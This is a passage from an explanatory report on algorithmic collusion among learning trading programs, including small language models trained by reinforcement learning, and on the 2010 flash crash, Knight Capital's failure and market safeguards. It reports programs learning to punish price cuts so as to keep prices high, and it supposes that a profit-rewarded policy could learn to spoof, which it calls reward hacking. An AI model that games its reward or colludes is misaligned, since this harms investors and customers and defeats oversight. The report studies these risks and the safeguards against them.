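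The other member sold more in the second to fifth periods and less later, which lowered the price while the deviator still had shares to sell. In all 10,000 paired tests, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained. The other member's costs hardly changed. Similar selling schedules would have earned it more and hurt the deviator less, so the response was harsher than its own interest required.

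This is the best evidence so far of enforcement between trading programs, but Koulouris and Campajola removed almost all random price movement. On average, the punisher changed its sales by at most about a tenth of a share in any period, which moves a price of 10 by roughly 0.0002. In a real market, ordinary price movements would hide a signal that small. The researchers list stronger random price movement and more traders as things to test next.

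### Language models in the same markets

Tran and Yu also trained small language models with reinforcement learning and ran a more careful version of the deviation test. They copied a running market, including every future random draw, and forced one agent in the copy to deviate. They then compared the two markets. Any difference beyond minor computing variation must have come from the deviation.

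The table shows how the model Qwen3-0.6B set prices against a copy of itself after training against three kinds of rival. The last column shows how much a firm gains or loses by cutting its price by 10%, as a share of one period's competitive profit.

| Rival in training | Price with a copy of itself | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Near the competitive price | None | No clear effect |
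| One that repeats the model's last price | Just above the monopoly price | None | +39% |
| One that often undercuts | Just above the monopoly price | Matches it in full | −18% |

The second and third pairs earn almost the same profits, about 1.5 times the competitive level, but only the third enforces its high price. The second model learned to avoid being punished but did not learn to punish a rival's price cuts. Enforcement appeared in four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, twice by a narrow margin. Even in the run shown here, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

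A profit or trading index can't show this difference, and it can also mislead. One trading model learned to set its order size equal to the asset value given in its prompt, a rule that doesn't depend on what the rival does. When two traders both follow this rule, they score −1.7 on the trading index at one level of noise, which indicates more aggressive trading than under competition. With twice the noise, the same rule scores 1.2, which indicates more restraint than in a full cartel.

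Tran and Yu found that no trading model given only a prompt, without market training, punished rivals unless instructed to. In the pricing game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched a rival's cut but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models also wrote about price wars but never started one, so what the models wrote was a poor guide to their behaviour. Tran and Yu warn that these results do not show that deployed systems are safe. The models they trained were tiny by current standards, and they did not test other companies' leading models.

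### How realistic are the learners?

Critics have long objected that the programs need far too much training. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners take about a million periods to settle, or about 114 years if prices change once an hour.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, uses a newer method, soft actor-critic, whose neural networks apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. It needed about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly prices. The profit index averaged about 0.3, much lower than for Q-learning. By then 36% of forced deviations were unprofitable, which Frick takes as evidence of enforcement. But the share had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and undercutting could gain little even without punishment. The share alone is therefore weak evidence of how many programs had learned to punish.

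Speed is less of an obstacle in trading. A program that acts once a second completes a million periods in about 43 trading days. But the market would have to stay much the same for those two months, and somebody would have to pay for the experiments.

Another complaint is that serious trading firms would not use a table of values. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, replaced the tables with two standard deep-learning methods and still found prices far above the competitive level with three and five sellers. But prices averaged above the monopoly price, which a successful cartel would have no reason to exceed. Hiding competitors' prices from the algorithms also made little difference. Both findings suggest that poor learning explains at least part of the high prices.

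Other deep-learning programs have settled closer to competition, including those in a 2024 pricing study cited by Tran and Yu. Koulouris and Campajola's traders without memory behaved similarly. Lillo and Macrì describe research that attributes high prices to simple programs that explore too little, and finds no collusion among more sophisticated ones. Koulouris and Campajola's October results are partial evidence against this explanation. Their programs explored trades on both sides of the competitive schedule, and their costs repeatedly came close to the competitive level during training, but the programs still moved away from it. Memory seems to matter more than whether a program uses a table or a neural network.

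The programs in these experiments are also usually of the same type and train together. Programs that two firms train separately might learn incompatible punishments, much as separately trained cars may learn different rules about who should yield. Calvano and colleagues found collusion between firms with different costs and demand, but both firms still used Q-learning. Schlechtinger and colleagues reply that firms may well buy the same leading product. That is plausible for online shops, but trading firms guard their methods closely and have more reason to build their own.

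### Does failed learning matter?

Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop a program that badly failed to maximise profit, so only real enforcement should worry the authorities. This is reasonable when the failure is expensive. In the over-pruning example, however, small orders cost the trader only $10 per trade, while the result of a large order varies by $130 either way. A firm would need about 680 trades of each kind before the $10 difference equalled two standard errors. In Frick's simulations, profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent, which no firm would notice.

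Both programs also earn more than they would if they competed, so their owners have little reason to complain. The reason the informed traders hold back doesn't matter to other investors, because the price reflects less news either way.

The distinction matters more for the remedy. A firm can remove over-pruning by calculating what untried orders would have earned, and this would increase its profit as long as its rivals kept trading with restraint. It would be less willing to abandon a working trigger strategy, because the punishment would reduce its profit.

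### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2023), summarised by Frick. It found that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but hardly changed when only one of them did. The increase took a couple of years to develop, which fits gradual learning. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted an algorithm, and they could not inspect the software or force a station to undercut its competitors.

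The research described here includes nothing comparable for financial markets. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds increasingly use AI to trade. This shows that learning programs are present in the market, but not that they collude. An investigator would see only prices and orders, and unusually restrained trading could also come from caution about risk or from weak information.

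### Collusion without an agreement

US and European competition law targets coordination between firms. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Dou and colleagues write that enforcers look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also covers looser "concerted practices". According to Schlechtinger and colleagues, if no coordination can be shown, the law generally treats even a collusive market outcome as neutral. Firms that agree to use software to keep prices high are therefore an ordinary cartel, but if their programs learn to do so independently, the firms have probably broken no cartel rule.

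Securities law provides another route because it prohibits market manipulation, and the Department of Justice and the SEC can both act when manipulation also harms competition. But manipulation cases generally depend on deception or intent, and a trader who buys fewer shares than a competing trader would deceives nobody. Dou and colleagues add that some communication between traders is lawful and helps markets work, so legal contact is harder to distinguish from illegal contact than it is among shops.

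In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the description of this behavior as collusion, asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" He is right about the everyday meaning of the word, and his objection is strongest for over-pruning, where no trader punishes another. But Dou and colleagues define collusion by its effect on profits and prices, and the behavior makes prices less informative whatever it is called. In a separate article on antitrust policy, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues are more cautious, calling algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still difficult to assess.

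Regulators could require deviation tests before a program trades. Tran and Yu's version needs a copy of both the program and its market, so a regulator would have to build a replica, and the program might behave differently there. A regulator who looked only for punishment would also miss over-pruning. Catching it would require checking whether a more aggressive order would have earned the program more.

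## Fast failures in automated markets

Collusion between trading programs would develop gradually, but automated markets can also fail within minutes. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 4% in a few minutes and then quickly rebounded. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software traded out of control for 45 minutes. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning played a part in either failure. Both are still useful cases because learned trading programs would run at the same speed in the same kind of market.

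### The crash of 6 May 2010

Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. The asset manager Waddell & Reed then began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect part of its investments against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, and it trades on an exchange owned by CME Group.

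A program carried out the sale, aiming to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Investigators from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, described the program in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Under this rule, the pace of the sale depended on how much the rest of the market traded. If the day's 5.7 million contracts had traded evenly over the stock market's six and a half hours, selling 75,000 would have taken nearly an hour. The program finished in about 20 minutes because volume was so high.

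High volume usually means that a market can absorb a large order, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds. They bought some of the contracts and soon tried to resell them, often to one another. According to the CFTC and SEC, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

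At 2:40 p.m. in New York, the S&P 500 was 4.35% below its previous close. Between 2:45 and 2:47 it was down 8.58%, according to slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010). At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders used the pause to enter, change and cancel orders, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, although nobody can know what the price would have done without it.

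### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010) rejected the emphasis on a single seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and that the program sold more than half of them while the price was recovering. The program accounted for less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. Waddell & Reed said the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily, as quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

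These figures show that most of the selling came from other traders, but they don't rule out the program as a cause, because those traders may have sold in response to it. The program's rule would also produce a share below 5% when volume is rising quickly. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the available orders before slower traders could. In the published version, Kirilenko and colleagues compared that day with the three before it and found that these traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Behaviour that causes little trouble on an ordinary day may therefore worsen a crash even if no program malfunctions.

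Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on a breakdown in the trading that links markets. Some traders normally buy contracts from a large seller in one market and quickly resell in another, which connects the seller to buyers in both. Menkveld (2017) explains that when these traders stop, the seller reaches only buyers in the first market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this explanation "suggestive".

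American authorities later prosecuted Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, for spoofing, or placing orders while intending to cancel them. On the day of the crash, his program kept large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and changed them more than 81,000 times to avoid trading. These orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell orders in the book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. But his program's orders were gone by 2:40 p.m., about five minutes before the low. A legal commentary by FindKnowDo calls the CFTC's earlier claim that he caused the crash unsupported.

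Most of these explanations are compatible. A large sale in a nervous market could have set off reactions that made the fall much worse, while false orders and weak links between markets left fewer buyers to stop it. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

### When a program's own sales raise its next order

A program that sells more as trading volume rises can get caught in a feedback loop. Its sales prompt other traders to buy and resell, which adds to the volume, so the program sells even more.

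Suppose other traders would exchange 10,000 contracts a minute without the program. The program sells a fraction $f$ of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells prompts $k$ further contracts of trading in the same minute. Total volume in minute $t$ is then

$$V_t = 10{,}000 + (1+k)\,f\,V_{t-1}$$

The loop's growth depends on the multiplier $m = (1+k)f$. If $m$ is below 1, each round of extra trading is smaller than the one before, and volume settles at $10{,}000/(1-m)$. If $m$ is above 1, each round is larger and volume keeps growing. With $f$ at 9%, $m$ reaches 1 at about 10 further contracts for every one sold.

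| Further contracts per contract sold | Multiplier | Program's sales in minute 1 | In minute 4 | In minute 8 | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 900 | 989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 4 | 0.45 | 900 | 1,569 | 1,634 | 47 minutes |
| 8 | 0.81 | 900 | 2,698 | 3,859 | 20 minutes |
| 12 | 1.17 | 900 | 4,626 | 13,296 | 10 minutes |

Even a feedback loop that dies out can speed up the sale considerably. If each contract the program sells prompts other traders to trade eight more, the program eventually sells nearly five times as much per minute as it would if nobody reacted. Faster selling usually has a larger market impact, and the extra volume doesn't reduce that impact if traders are only passing the same contracts around.

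A second seller can make a stable loop unstable. If each program sells 9% of volume and each contract sold leads the market to trade eight more, the multiplier is 0.81 with one program and 1.62 with two. Each seller could have tested its program alone and found that the loop died out.

Capping sales at a fixed rate, such as 1,500 contracts a minute, would break the loop because sales would stop rising with volume. A minimum price would also stop the program if the market fell too far. The reaction changes from minute to minute in a real market, so the example shows how such a loop works but not how strong it was in 2010.

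### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

At Knight, by contrast, a software fault was clearly to blame. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it back nine years. Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and they did not retest Power Peg.

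In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete because it had no working counter.

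Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. For 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the share price moved by more than 10%.

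The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits, and the tool fell behind when trading was heavy. The router also had no control that compared the orders it sent with the orders it received.

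Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. Similarly, after KataGo's developers trained it against one known attack, other attacks still worked.

### What learned policies might change

Similar programs may react alike to the same event. Firms could train their programs on the same records with the same methods, or build them on the same language model. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many programs. Suppose the net sales of each of 50 programs vary from minute to minute with a standard deviation of 100 contracts. If the programs are independent, their combined sales have a standard deviation of about 700 contracts. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation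 is about 2,300.

A policy's training may also not include conditions like those in a crash. A policy trained on ordinary days might treat heavy volume as a sign that selling is easy, which was wrong on 6 May 2010. A policy that uses order book data could learn to react to orders that a spoofer plans to cancel. If its reward is profit alone, it could also learn to spoof, which would be reward hacking.

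A program that keeps exploring makes deliberate mistakes as well as accidental ones. If a router as busy as Knight's chose 1% of its trades at random, it would make about 40,000 random trades in 45 minutes. Freezing the policy removes this risk, and a firm that needs exploration can restrict it to very small orders.

Learned policies could also prevent some failures. The execution policies that Nevmyvaka and colleagues trained considered the spread and the cost of selling immediately, whereas the 2010 program ignored the price. A policy with this information could sell more slowly when buyers disappear, if its training included such conditions and its deadline allowed it to wait.

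### What financial authorities know so far

Simultaneous selling by AI programs is still mostly a forecast. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) suggested that AI could make markets more efficient, but that more advanced trading strategies could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, although this could change quickly.

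Surveys of AI use can make the risk look more immediate than it is. Euronext cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms used AI agents, but that figure does not show how many let agents place orders.

The Bank is now testing some of these conjectures with experiments. In April 2026 it told Parliament that it would test for herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It is working with Germany's central bank and an innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate markets and find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. The results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms use, as with the simulated traders described earlier.

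The evidence of herding is firmer for ordinary investment funds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that hedge funds amplified movements in UK government bond yields by reducing their borrowing after war began in the Middle East. The Bank also warned that in many government bond markets, a few hedge funds follow similar strategies with borrowed money. Programs that act alike could plausibly have the same effect, but the Bank did not attribute these movements to AI. Its main concerns about AI in that report were cyber-attacks and operational failures.

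International guidance is at an early stage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, opened a consultation in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI.

### Brakes on orders, firms and markets

One existing safeguard is to check each order against pre-trade limits before it reaches an exchange. Under a US rule adopted in November 2010, brokers must block orders that exceed set limits on price or size, appear to be duplicates, or would take the firm past a capital threshold. Knight agreed to pay $12 million for breaking this rule, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

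A kill switch cancels a program's orders or disconnects it from the market. A trading halt stops everyone from trading a share or contract for a time. CME's current version for futures usually lasts 2 to 10 seconds, according to the trading company Topstep. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

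| Brake | The 2010 crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Would probably have allowed the program's small, genuine orders | Could have stopped the trading within seconds |
| Kill switch | Could have stopped the program, but nothing marked it as faulty | Could have stopped new orders, but not removed the shares already bought |
| Trading halt | Stopped the fall in futures | Would have acted only after prices had moved |
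| Testing | Would have needed a simulated market that reacted to the sales | A test of Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter |

Pre-trade limits, kill switches and trading halts work without anyone understanding the policy. A $2 million position limit has the same effect whether a programmer wrote the trading rule or a neural network learned it. The safety guards on Interstate 24 also work this way. Testing depends more on the policy, because engineers have to guess which situations might cause it to fail, and a policy that keeps learning can change after the test.

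Limits on individual firms can't prevent every crash, because 50 programs could each sell a permitted amount at the same moment and together cause one. Only a market-wide safeguard can respond to their combined effect. Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

Such a brake has to cover related markets too. In 2010 the pause applied only to futures, and some shares traded for as little as a penny before the market returned to normal. CME Group later called for uniform price limits across share and futures markets.

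### Why a market can stop more safely than traffic

An exchange can stop trading without deciding what anybody should buy or sell. Traders keep the shares and money they had, and can use the pause to check their programs or offer to buy. Stopping a car safely, however, still requires something to steer, watch the traffic behind and find a safe place to stop. At 65 mph a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so switching off its driving policy for the length of CME's five-second pause could cause a crash.

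During a trading halt, a fund that needs cash cannot sell, and losses can still grow if the news gets worse. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. When trading resumes, a program that has not changed may keep selling, so a pause of a few seconds helps only if other traders return with enough orders to buy.
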